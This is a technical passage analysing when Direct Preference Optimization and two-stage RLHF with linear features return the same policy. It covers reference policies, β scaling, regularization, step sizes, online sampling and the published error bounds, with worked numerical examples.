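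Under this assumption, omitting the reference policy is harmless, because with shared features, including it only changes the map from policy to reward weights from ω = βθ to ω = β(θ − θ0). The inverse map is θ = θ0 + ω/β, which Zhou et al. use to turn a logistic regression estimate into a policy. If the reward features are a matrix M times the policy features, the inverse map becomes θ = θ0 + Mᵀω/β.

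We can check this with the reference policy (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) from the earlier discussion of disfavored responses and β = 1. On the wide features, θ0 = (log 18, 0) = (2.890, 0). Adding the reward weights (1, 2) gives θ = (3.890, 2) and the policy (0.854, 0.129, 0.017), which is the same policy we get with the factor left in.

The shift also shows why log-linear policies are a special case in the work of Gopalan's group. They replace a general policy's implicit reward with a linear approximation around θ0, which becomes accurate as β grows. For a log-linear policy, the gradient of log π at θ0 is ψ minus its average under the reference policy. That average depends only on the prompt, so the linear formula gives the right reward differences at every β.

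### A reference policy outside the class

Now suppose that the class still omits the factor π_ref but does not contain the reference policy. This could happen if the developer takes the reference policy from a different model. The implicit reward difference is then

βθᵀ[ψ(x,y) − ψ(x,y′)] − β log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

The second term is an offset, the statistical name for a regression input whose coefficient is fixed. It is there because DPO's prediction depends on the reference policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO predicts y beats y′ when the ratio of y's probability to y′'s is higher under the policy than under the reference policy, even if the policy gives y′ the higher probability.

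A linear reward has no such offset, and no choice of reward features can restore the match. The reward model can always set its weights to zero, and the Gibbs policy for a zero reward is π_ref, which is not in the policy class. When the reward and policy share features, no linear reward has its Gibbs policy in the class. If a reward with weights ω did, subtracting ω/β from that policy's weights would give π_ref, so π_ref would also be in the class.

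Zhou's group remarks that, in its setting, assuming a realizable policy is equivalent to assuming a realizable reward. This equivalence requires the reference policy to be in the policy class. If it isn't, and the reward model and policy share features, the reward and the policy cannot both be realizable.

The narrow feature provides a small case. Keep the usual comparisons, spread equally over the three pairs, and the reference policy (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Policies proportional to exp(θψ) must satisfy π(a1)π(a2) = π(a3)², and this reference policy does not. Write u = βθ and b = β log 18. The implicit rewards relative to a3 are u − b for a1 and −u for a2, and the condition for a minimum of the DPO loss is

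2σ(2u − b) + σ(u − b) − σ(−u) = 0.388.

With b = 0, this reduces to the earlier equation for the narrow feature, whose solution is −0.426. With β = 1, the offset is b = 2.890 and the solution is u = 0.950. The reference policy does not enter the reward model's fit, so the reward model's weight stays at −0.426, and the second stage must then find the best policy in a class that excludes the Gibbs policy.

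| Policy, β = 1 | a1 | a2 | a3 | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Both methods, factor π_ref included | 0.823 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 1.037 |
| Two-stage RLHF, factor omitted | 0.851 | 0.020 | 0.129 | 0.890 |
| DPO, factor omitted | 0.651 | 0.097 | 0.252 | 0.846 |

The DPO policy still makes a1 about 2.6 times as likely as a3, but the reference policy makes it 18 times as likely, so DPO's implicit reward predicts that a3 usually beats a1. It also predicts that a3 usually beats a2, although people prefer a2 to a3 88% of the time. The class has a single weight for both keeping a1 likely and expressing preferences among all three responses.

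The simplest remedy is to put the factor π_ref back into the policy class. Another is to drop the reference policy from the loss, which gives the implicit reward β log π(y|x); *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyzes this reward. The offset then disappears and ω = βθ again, but the matching second stage must replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

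### What β does

When the classes match, changing β does not change the fitted reward. It only rescales θ, or θ − θ0 if the policy class omits the reference-policy factor. A developer who has fitted DPO at one β can therefore get the policy for any other β by rescaling, without retraining.

An offset breaks this rule, because it grows with β while the comparisons stay the same. In the narrow case above, the fitted rewards relative to a3 are:

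| Fit | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, any β | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | −0.57 | 0.28 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | −1.17 | −0.28 | 0 |
| DPO, β = 1 | −1.94 | −0.95 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the offset is small, and DPO ranks the responses in the same order as the reward model. By β = 0.5, DPO ranks a3 first, although people like that response least.

The main text of Nika's paper gives the offset as log(μ(y_w|x)/μ(y_l|x)), without the factor β that a proof in Appendix F includes. The version with β is correct, since it follows from the definition of the implicit reward. The two versions agree at β = 1, but with the main text's offset, βθ would have the same best value at every β, and all three DPO rows of the table would be (−1.94, −0.95, 0).

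## Training choices that separate the methods even with the same features

The equality of the two losses guarantees matching results only when both methods exactly minimize the plain loss on the same fixed list of comparisons. In practice, developers limit or penalize the weights, stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, or collect new comparisons during training. Several of these choices separate the methods because the reward weights ω and the policy weights θ express the same preferences on different scales, with ω = βθ, so a setting copied from one method to the other changes in strength.

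Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the wide features, the uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the default value in Rafailov et al.'s experiments. With these settings and exact training on unlimited comparisons, both methods give a2 a probability above 0.999.

### Limits and penalties on the weights

Theoretical work often assumes that the weight vectors ω and θ have lengths of at most F and B, respectively. A policy with weights of length B has an implicit reward with weights of length βB, so the reward and policy classes match only if F = βB. A mismatch has no effect as long as neither limit is reached.

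Suppose a developer sets both limits to 5. The true reward weights (1, 2) have length 2.24, so the reward model fits the comparisons exactly. The matching policy weights (10, 20) have length 22.4, which exceeds the limit. DPO instead returns θ = (0.94, 4.91), whose implicit reward puts a2 ahead of a3 by 0.49 instead of 2. If the second stage of RLHF has the same limit on θ, it returns (−0.65, 4.96). DPO fits the comparisons as closely as the limit allows, so it still ranks a1 above a3, as people do. RLHF maximizes the KL-regularized objective, which at this β is mostly expected reward, and lowering the weight of a1 is an easy way to move probability to a2.

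A ridge penalty adds (λ/2) times the squared length of the weights to the average loss. Substituting θ = ω/β gives

L(βθ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² = L(ω) + (λ/(2β²))‖ω‖².

A penalty of λ on the policy weights thus acts like a penalty of λ/β² on the reward weights, which is 100λ at β = 0.1. (For a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, the factor is 1/β.) With λ = 0.01 in both methods, the results are far apart:

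| Fit, β = 0.1 | Rewards of a1, a2, a3 | Predicted probability that a2 beats a3 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, no penalty | (1, 2, 0) | 0.881 | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) |
| Two-stage RLHF, λ = 0.01 | (0.80, 1.71, 0) | 0.847 | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) |
| DPO, λ = 0.01 | (0.01, 0.18, 0) | 0.544 | (0.143, 0.731, 0.126) |

The DPO penalty would have to be λβ² = 0.0001 to match the reward model. Alternatively, the developer can divide the policy features by β. The matching θ and ω are then equal, so every limit, penalty and step size has the same effect in both methods.

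With a penalty, some feature changes that were harmless before affect the result. Multiplying the reward features by ten makes the ridge penalty 100 times weaker, because the same rewards need weights only a tenth as large and the penalty depends on their squares. Rotating the features is still harmless because it preserves the length of the weight vector.

### Step sizes and early stopping

Gradient descent has the same scale problem. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(βθ) with respect to θ is β∇L(βθ), so a step of size η changes θ by −ηβ∇L(βθ). Multiplying by β gives the change in the implicit reward's weights:

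ω ← ω − β²η∇L(ω).

One factor of β comes from the gradient and the other from converting θ to ω. At β = 0.1, DPO's implicit reward therefore changes 100 times more slowly than the reward of a model trained with the same step size.

If the reward model and DPO both start at zero and take 100 steps of size 1, the reward weights end within 0.02 of (1, 2), and a fully trained second stage then gives a2 nearly all the probability. DPO reaches θ = (0.08, 1.88), an implicit reward of only (0.008, 0.188), which is about where the reward model was after its first step. The DPO policy is (0.125, 0.759, 0.116). Stopping both runs here therefore gives different policies, even though both runs were converging to the same minimum.

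A DPO step size of η/β² makes the two paths identical. It is as stable as the original step size was for the reward model, because the DPO loss has β² times the curvature. The correction is different for Adam, a common optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This division cancels the factor of β in the gradient and leaves only the conversion factor, so the matching step size is about η/β.

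In RLHF, one can also stop the second training run early, before the policy reaches the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. DPO has no corresponding step.

### Pairs that one side always wins

The weights grow without limit when a response with its own free weight never loses a comparison, which is common in small data sets. Suppose people compare each pair in the running example once. Under the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the three labels form a cycle with probability 0.127. In the other 87% of cases they form a ranking, and the top response has never lost, so no finite weights minimize the training loss.

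Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO is more prone than RLHF to drift from the reference policy despite the KL penalty. If y always beats y′, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference. They argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because its reward model is underfitted. Training keeps the rewards finite, often with explicit regularization, so the second stage produces a policy closer to the reference. They argue that DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

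The first half of the argument applies to both methods when they share features, because their losses are then equal. An appendix to the same paper proves that the optimal policies are the same whenever the reward loss has a minimizer, an assumption added to exclude infinite rewards.

The second half depends on how much each method underfits, and the scale factors answer that. Take a single comparison, which a1 wins against a3:

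| Training, β = 0.1 | Lead of a1 in the reward model | Lead of a1 in DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 gradient steps of size 1 | 4.59 | 0.44 |

Under the same settings, DPO underfits more than RLHF. With the ridge penalty, the DPO policy makes a1 about 55 times as likely as a3. RLHF divides the reward gap of 3.36 by β = 0.1, so its policy makes a1 more than 10¹⁴ times as likely as a3. The methods agree at β = 1, and RLHF underfits more when β is above 1.

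Underfitting does protect a policy, but DPO can underfit too, as Gheshlaghi Azar's group acknowledges by mentioning early stopping as a remedy. The remaining claim is that developers regularize reward models more than they regularize DPO. The paper's experiments don't test this because they don't include two-stage RLHF. They compare DPO with the group's own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target. In one experiment with three responses and one comparison per pair, 18,000 steps of Adam drove DPO to a deterministic policy at every KL strength, while strong regularization kept IPO near the reference. A reward model trained equally far on the same features would have led to the same deterministic policy as DPO.

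### The conditional-equivalence theorem

The theorem in Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper also relies on a one-sided pair. The paper makes the equivalence conditional on how the optimal RLHF policy ranks each pair. Its RLHF baseline is the Gibbs policy for the true reward r⋆, with no fitted reward model, so the theorem compares DPO trained on data with an ideal policy that needs no data. The identity instead compares DPO with RLHF on a reward fitted to the same comparisons.

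The proof that the condition is necessary starts with a pair that violates it, where the ideal policy gives the preferred response the lower probability. It then shifts some probability from the other response to the preferred one and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation includes only the comparisons that the preferred response wins. If a response wins every comparison, raising its probability relative to the other's lowers the loss whatever the reference policy, so the same argument would work for a pair that satisfies the condition. The proof of sufficiency, by contrast, assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

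The earlier example with the reference policy (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and β = 1 violates the condition for a2 against a1, so it gives a check. Raise a2's lead in the implicit reward from its true value of 1 to 2:

| Labels for a2 against a1 | Loss at a lead of 1 | Loss at a lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a2 always wins | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| a2 wins 73.1% of the time | 0.582 | 0.665 |

The proof relies on the first row. With Bradley–Terry labels, the loss rises when the policy moves away from the ideal one. With one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling, but so does the loss of a reward model fitted to the same labels, so the counterexample doesn't refute the identity. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that the substitution behind DPO holds whatever the ideal policy prefers. It also places DPO's optimum at an infinite log-ratio, which is the one-sided case.

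Their experiments show that a poor reference policy is a practical problem. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, 45.5% of preference pairs violate the condition. The group also built worse reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. At 20%, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 27.6% for their method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss. This result supports the margin as a remedy, but the experiments can't show whether DPO and RLHF diverge because they include no RLHF run.

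### Comparisons that leave a direction unseen

When the comparisons leave some weights undetermined, both methods have the same tied solutions, as noted earlier, but a training run ends at only one of them. Two weight vectors tie when their difference v satisfies vᵀ[ψ(x,y_w) − ψ(x,y_l)] = 0 for every comparison in the data.

The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Every gradient is a weighted sum of feature differences, so no step moves the weights along v. DPO normally starts at the reference policy, where θ = 0. Both methods reach the same policy if the reward weights also start at zero, but not if they are initialized at random.

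Suppose β = 1 and people compare only a1 with a3, so the second wide weight never changes. DPO leaves it at 0 and returns the policy (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). If the reward model's second weight starts at 0.5, RLHF returns (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). The policies differ only because the second weight started at different values.

Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) claims that every policy RLHF can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce some of the policies that minimize it. The paper's example has three responses, a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability minimizes the DPO loss, including (0.1, 0, 0.9). RLHF can't return that policy, because the Gibbs policy gives the third response zero probability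 whenever the reference policy does.

The example depends on the reference policy giving the third response zero probability. A log-linear policy that includes the factor π_ref also gives that response zero probability, so DPO on this class can't return (0.1, 0, 0.9) either. Instead, DPO approaches (1, 0, 0), as RLHF does. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, the two sets are equal, by the earlier argument for matching classes.

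A very small reference probability doesn't offer much protection either. If the third response's reference probability is one in a million instead of 0, RLHF makes that response nine times as likely as the first when the reward model scores it about 15.3β higher, which is only 1.5 at β = 0.1. No comparison in the data would contradict such a score.

Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO gave them low probability, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. With shared linear features, the penalty can't have this effect because DPO's implicit reward already includes it. Their reward model and policy were separate multilayer networks, so the difference between PPO and DPO may come from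 different function classes or from different choices among tied solutions.

How many policies tie for the lowest DPO loss depends on the features. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that DPO has a unique solution if the sampling distribution covers every response. Otherwise, some solutions give the sampled responses arbitrarily small probability. For example, if people compare only a1 with a3, raising the second weight of the wide features far enough moves nearly all the probability to a2 while the loss stays at its minimum. With the narrow feature, the same comparison is enough for a unique solution, because the single weight also determines the probability of a2. In general, any minimizer is unique if the feature differences in the data span the feature space, which may take far fewer comparisons than there are responses.

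*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2025) treats these ties as a flaw in the equivalence. It argues that the DPO loss can have many minimizers, only one of which has an implicit reward that tracks the true reward as the RLHF solution requires. It attributes this to the Bradley–Terry model, whose maximum-likelihood estimate may not be unique, and proposes a preference model whose estimate is always unique. DPO's minimizer can indeed be non-unique, but this argument again compares DPO with the true reward, and a reward model fitted to the same comparisons has the same ties. The problem also isn't limited to the logistic loss, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that their squared loss has infinitely many minimizers when one of three responses never appears in the data.

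### New comparisons during training

The identity also requires both methods to use the same comparisons. Online DPO draws new pairs from a distribution that can depend on the current policy, has people label them, and continues training. Shi and colleagues state in Proposition 7 that online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF even when the reward and policy classes match, if those classes contain neither the true reward nor the optimal policy.

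When a model is misspecified, its fit depends on how often people compare each pair of responses. Shi et al. show that the gradient of the KL-regularized objective weights the error on each pair by how often the current policy would produce that pair. Sampling pairs from the reference policy gives different weights. Sampling from the current policy brings the weights closer to those in the gradient, but the logistic function still distorts them because the loss measures errors in probabilities rather than in rewards. The PILAF sampler compensates by drawing a pair more often when the implicit rewards of its two responses are far apart.

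The narrow feature with β = 1 shows the effect. The stationarity condition for online DPO is the same as the earlier one, except that each pair's term is multiplied by π_θ(y)π_θ(y′). The second row of the table below gives the solution, and the last column gives the KL-regularized objective under the true reward.

| Source of the comparisons | θ | Policy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 1.109 |
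| Current policy | −0.87 | (0.111, 0.626, 0.263) | 1.152 |
| PILAF sampler | −0.73 | (0.135, 0.583, 0.281) | 1.146 |

As the policy makes a2 more likely, more of the comparisons involve a2, so ranking it correctly counts for more in the fit. The result is close to 1.154, the best value any policy on the narrow feature can reach. The PILAF sampler does slightly worse here than plain sampling from the policy. Its correction relies on an approximation. Shi and colleagues warn that this approximation can fail when the implicit reward fits the true reward poorly, which is unavoidable with this feature.

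The advantage comes from the new comparisons, though, and RLHF can use them too. A reward model that uses the narrow feature also gets a weight of −0.87 when it is fit to comparisons drawn from online DPO's final policy. The second stage then returns the same policy that online DPO found.

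## What the equivalence implies for published error bounds

An error bound limits how far a learned policy can fall short of the best one after n comparisons. If two methods return the same policy, a bound proved for one must hold for the other. Nika and colleagues prove a separate bound for each method and conclude that two-stage RLHF and DPO learn at different rates. The rates can't differ when the reward model and the policy share features, so the equivalence can be used to test the two theorems.

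### The two theorems

Nika and colleagues measure a policy by its suboptimality gap G(π), the highest expected true reward any policy can reach minus the expected true reward of π. The gap excludes the KL penalty, although both methods include it. They therefore write G(π) = G_β(π) + D(π), where G_β(π) is the policy's shortfall in the KL-regularized objective and D(π) is the remainder.

Both theorems assume that the true reward is linear, that the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective is log-linear, and that each method solves its optimization problem exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, Theorem 4.1 gives for RLHF

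G = D + Θ( Λ_R √[ (d_R + log(6/δ)) / (S_R² n) + λF² ] ),

and Theorem 4.2 gives for DPO, once n is large enough,

G = D + Θ( Λ_P (d_P + 1)/(βn) + βλΛ_P B² ).

The symbol Θ means that the expression is correct up to constant factors, both as an upper bound and as a worst-case lower bound.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d_R, d_P | Number of reward features and of policy features |
| F, B | Limits on the lengths of the reward weights and of the policy weights |
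| S_R | 1/(2 + e^(−2F) + e^(2F)), the smallest slope of σ over reward differences up to 2F |
| λ | A small positive number that the analyst chooses |
| Λ_R, Λ_P | 1/√(s + λ), where s is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the feature differences in the data |

Λ is large when the comparisons barely test some direction in feature space. The proof counts the reference policy's offset as another regression variable, which adds the 1 in d_P + 1. This 1 is unnecessary because the offset's coefficient is fixed, but it doesn't affect the rate.

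If data coverage and the limits on the weights are fixed and λ is small, RLHF has an error of order √(d_R/n) and DPO has one of order d_P/(βn), each in addition to its D term. Nika and colleagues conclude that, with equal dimensions and similar D terms, RLHF does better when n is below d and DPO does better when n is much larger than d. With d = 100, β = 1 and a million comparisons, these orders are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.0001 for DPO.

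### The conflict

If both methods use the same features, the same β and a reference policy inside the class, and neither reaches its limit on the weights, they return the same policy π̂. G, G_β and D therefore each have the same value for both methods.

The two upper bounds are compatible, since an error below 0.0001 is also below 0.01. But the lower bound for RLHF conflicts with the upper bound for DPO. Theorem 4.1 implies that G_β(π̂) is at least of order √(d/n) on some problems, while Theorem 4.2 caps it at order d/(βn) on every problem that meets the assumptions. For large n, the two bounds can't both hold for the same policy.

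Nika's group assumes independent data for the two stages of RLHF, which a developer could get by splitting the comparisons in half. The reward model would then train on n/2 comparisons, and RLHF and DPO would produce different policies, but halving n changes the error only by a constant factor.

### The loss is quadratic in the reward error

Let π* be the Gibbs policy for the true reward ω*ᵀψ. The earlier identity V(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) gives, on average over prompts,

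G_β(π̂) = V(π*) − V(π̂) = β KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

Both policies are log-linear, with weights θ̂ = ω̂/β and θ* = ω*/β. Write A(θ) for log Z_θ(x), the logarithm of the log-linear policy's denominator. Its gradient is the average feature vector under π_θ, so substituting the formula for π_θ into the KL divergence gives

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = A(θ*) − A(θ̂) − (θ* − θ̂)ᵀ∇A(θ̂).

The right side is the error of a first-order Taylor expansion of A. It therefore equals ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀC(θ̂ − θ*), where C is the second derivative of A at some point between θ̂ and θ*. That second derivative is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy at that point. Replacing θ by ω/β leaves

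G_β(π̂) = (1/2β) (ω̂ − ω*)ᵀ C (ω̂ − ω*).

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a result of the same form for reward classes that need not be linear. Their Lemma 3.9 uses the variance of the reward error instead of the quadratic form and omits the factor ½, which doesn't affect the rate.

It remains to bound the error in the weights. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues shows that ω̂ − ω*, measured along the directions that the comparisons test, has length of order √(d/n). The loss depends on the square of that length. Since the features have length at most 1, no eigenvalue of C exceeds 1, and

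G_β(π̂) ≤ constant × (Λ²/β) × [ (d + log(1/δ))/(S²n) + λF² ],

which is of order d/(βn) when λ is of order 1/n. The derivation uses only the fitted weights and the Gibbs policy, so it covers RLHF and DPO alike.

In the running example with wide features and β = 1, suppose the fitted reward of a1 is too high by some amount and the other two rewards are correct:

| Error in the reward of a1 | Change in the probability of a1 | Error × change | Loss G_β |
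|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.0325 | 0.0167 |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |

Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. With n comparisons spread equally over the three pairs, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression gives an average loss of about 1.49/n at β = 1. At β = 0.5 the loss is 1.38/n, even though the rate d/(βn) doubles. A smaller β also concentrates the policy on a2, which shrinks C, so the factor 1/β describes the worst case.

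### Where the square root comes from

In Appendix B, Nika and colleagues take the same quadratic step for DPO. They take the estimation error of the weights from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which proves matching upper and lower bounds for models with one quality score per item and shows how the error depends on which pairs people compare. Theorem J.7 restates the squared error of θ as d/(βn). It should be d/(β²n), because the regression estimates βθ with a squared error of order d/n. The next step of the proof requires the corrected version, and Theorem 4.2 has the right power of β. However, under the paper's definition of Λ_P, that step produces Λ_P², where Theorem 4.2 has Λ_P.

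The RLHF proof, in Appendix A, takes a different route. After the other terms cancel or drop out, the regularized gap is at most

(average features under π* − average features under π̂)ᵀ (ω* − ω̂),

plus a term from sampling prompts. Nika and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product by the length of the feature difference times the length of the weight error. They use the rate √(d/n) for the weight error but treat the feature difference as a constant. It isn't one, because π̂ approaches π* as the weights improve, and the feature difference shrinks at the same rate as the weight error. The table above shows this in its second column. The exact value of the product is β[KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂)], or about twice the loss, so it was already quadratic before the inequality.

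Zhao and colleagues trace the slow rates in earlier work on KL-regularized RLHF to the same linear step. Those analyses bound the loss by the average absolute error of the reward, as one would without a penalty, so the number of samples they require for a loss of ε is proportional to 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues use the curvature that the penalty adds to reduce this to 1/ε for small ε.

The term from sampling prompts bounds how much the second-stage policy could lose because RLHF optimizes over a sample of prompts instead of their full distribution. This term is of order √(1/n) and would by itself prevent a faster rate. With shared features, the actual loss is zero, as shown earlier, as long as the sampled prompts determine every weight.

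These steps explain a loose upper bound, but Nika and colleagues also claim a lower bound in Theorem 4.1. To support it, they cite Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues, which concerns expected reward without a KL penalty. Its proof uses d/3 prompts, each with two good responses whose rewards differ by a small amount Δ, and which one is better varies from prompt to prompt. If Δ is of order √(d/n), the data aren't enough to identify the better response reliably, and each wrong choice lowers the reward for that prompt by Δ.

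A KL penalty with fixed β reduces the loss from ranking responses in the wrong order. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and their true rewards differ by Δ. The fitted reward has the same gap but reverses the order. If Δ is small relative to β, both π̂ and π* stay close to an even split, and the loss is about Δ²/(2β). For Δ = 0.01 and β = 1 that is 0.00005, compared with 0.01 for a policy that always picks the wrong response.

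The lower bound also can't separate the two methods, because it holds for any procedure that learns from the comparisons, including DPO. To adapt the bound, Nika et al. set the reference policy equal to the policy with the highest expected reward. But then a learner could return the reference policy and have no error. RLHF would return it because the best policy in these examples puts all its probability on one response per prompt, and the penalty is infinite for any policy that departs from it.

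A lower bound for the right objective does exist. Theorem 4.6 of Zhao and colleagues shows that, for β below 1/4 and small ε, some problems need at least on the order of

min( d/(βε), d/ε² )

comparisons to bring G_β down to ε. (They state it with the logarithm of a covering number, which for linear rewards is proportional to d up to a logarithmic factor.) The fast rate applies when ε is below β and the slow one when it is above, so the switch comes at about n = d/β². With d = 10 and β = 0.1, that is 1,000 comparisons.

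The upper bounds are consistent with the equivalence once each is applied to both methods. Both bounds hold for RLHF and DPO, but the square-root bound that Nika and colleagues prove for RLHF is tighter below d/β² comparisons, and the DPO bound is tighter above that number. Zhao and colleagues limit their upper bounds to reward learning, arguing that a developer can clip a reward model but has no comparable way to bound DPO's implicit reward. That difference disappears when the two methods share linear features and have matching limits on the weights, F = βB.

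The identity can also be used to check the bounds on training time. Nika and colleagues show that, after t steps of gradient descent, the squared error of the reward weights relative to the best fit is at most of order (1 − 1/n)^t. For DPO they get (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t, with a step size of order 1/β². As noted earlier, the two training paths are identical apart from scale when DPO's step size is 1/β² times the reward model's. The squared error of θ is then exactly 1/β² times that of ω at every step, so both errors shrink by the same factor per step. The slower rate in the DPO bound for β below 1 therefore comes from how the bound was proved, not from DPO itself.

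### Choosing β after fitting the reward

Nika and colleagues have a reason to measure performance by unregularized reward. If the aim is high true reward, the penalty is only a means to it. RLHF can set the penalty after fitting the reward, so, as they point out, it can effectively use β = 0, which removes the effect of D on its bound. DPO can't train at β = 0 because its loss is then log 2 for every policy.

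If RLHF uses a β near zero and DPO uses 0.1, the two methods solve different problems, and their errors may well differ. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, which requires the same β, but it doesn't support a large-sample advantage for DPO either. At a fixed β, D stays positive no matter how much data is collected. In the running example with β = 1, unlimited comparisons give an expected reward of 1.575, while always choosing a2 would give 2. The gap of 0.425 is entirely D and is the same for both methods. A loss of 1.49/n soon becomes negligible compared with this gap as n grows.

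To make G go to zero, β has to shrink as n grows. Nika and colleagues bound D by β times K, the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy. The total for DPO is then at most of order

βK + d/(βn),

which is smallest at β = √(d/(nK)), where it equals 2√(dK/n). They reach the same order and note that, at this β, DPO matches RLHF's dependence on n, so that only the dimensions separate the methods. With equal dimensions, then, their own analysis gives both methods the rate √(d/n) once β is tuned for expected reward.

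In this setting, a developer can choose β late with DPO as well as with RLHF. The rescaling described earlier changes β after DPO training, and a large enough multiple of θ̂ gives a policy close to the one that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward.

Going that far has a drawback for either method. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first two n − 1 times and the second with the third only once. That single comparison favors the second response with probability 0.27, and when it does and n is large, the fitted reward model usually ranks one of the two worst responses first. The expected loss from picking the top-ranked response is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, so more data of this kind doesn't help. In Theorem 4.1, Λ_R grows like √n for this problem, which cancels the improvement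 from larger n. Zhu and colleagues take such failures as a reason to keep the policy near data the reward model has seen, which is one purpose of the KL penalty.

### How later work revises the comparison

Shi and colleagues discuss this analysis as the closest earlier study, but they measure policies by the KL-regularized objective, which removes D from the comparison. They use this objective because both methods were designed to maximize it and because the unregularized measure includes a bias that neither method can avoid.

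The paper does not identify the conflict between the two theorems. Its related-work section lists the rates as Θ(d_P/n) for DPO and Θ(√(d_R/n)) for RLHF and presents the paper's own results as an improvement. Yet its remark about the linear bandit, mentioned earlier, rules out different rates when the features are shared. To find a real statistical gap at equal dimensions, the paper considers policies that generate a response token by token and true rewards that depend on only a few features. The reward model and the policy then have different functions to learn, so the identity no longer applies.

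## When the policy lacks features that the reward has

In the simplest case not covered by the equivalence, the reward model has the wide features and the policy has only the narrow one. The reward model can then reproduce the true rewards (1, 2, 0), but the policy class does not contain the Gibbs policy for those rewards. Both methods therefore have to approximate, and they approximate different things.

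DPO never uses the reward features, so only RLHF can benefit from the extra ones. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, DPO still returns θ = −0.426 and an expected reward of 1.167, as in the matched narrow case.

### Two approximations in place of one

RLHF approximates the Gibbs policy π_r for its fitted reward. As noted earlier, it picks the policy in the class with the smallest average KL divergence from π_r, which for each prompt is

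Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_r(y|x) ).

The weights in this sum are the probabilities of the policy being chosen, so errors on responses that the policy rarely produces cost little.

DPO approximates comparison probabilities. For a pair y and y′, let p be the true probability that y wins, q the probability that the implicit reward predicts, and n the number of times people compared the two. The count-weighted fit described earlier, Proposition 1 of Gopalan and colleagues, then minimizes

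Σ n [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs. Here the weights are the counts n, which depend on how the developer collected the data.

The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" are ambiguous here because papers use them differently. Gopalan and colleagues call the DPO fit a reverse-KL projection. Swamy and colleagues call the same kind of fit to comparison data a forward-KL projection and use "reverse" for the second stage of RLHF.

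For a log-linear policy and a single prompt, setting the derivatives to zero makes the contrast more concrete. Write Δr for the difference in reward between the two responses of a pair and Δψ for the difference in policy features. The RLHF policy satisfies

Σ π_θ(y) π_θ(y′) [ Δr − βθᵀΔψ ] Δψ = 0,

and the DPO policy satisfies

Σ n [ σ(Δr) − σ(βθᵀΔψ) ] Δψ = 0.

Here Δr comes from the fitted reward in the RLHF condition and from the true reward in the DPO condition. If the policy features can match every reward difference, all the brackets are zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, as described earlier, the conditions differ in how they weight the pairs and in whether they measure errors in rewards or in probabilities. When two responses already differ greatly in reward, a large error in that difference can change the win probability very little. For example, reward differences of 5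 and 10 correspond to win probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995.

### Solving the running example

With β = 1 and the narrow feature, the products π_θ(y)π_θ(y′) for the pairs a1–a2, a1–a3 and a2–a3 are in the ratio 1 : e^θ : e^(−θ). The RLHF condition becomes

2(−1 − 2θ) + e^θ(1 − θ) − e^(−θ)(2 + θ) = 0.

At θ = −0.995 the three terms are 1.980, 0.738 and −2.718, which sum to zero. RLHF therefore returns the policy (0.091, 0.664, 0.245), with an expected reward of 1.418 and a regularized objective of 1.154.

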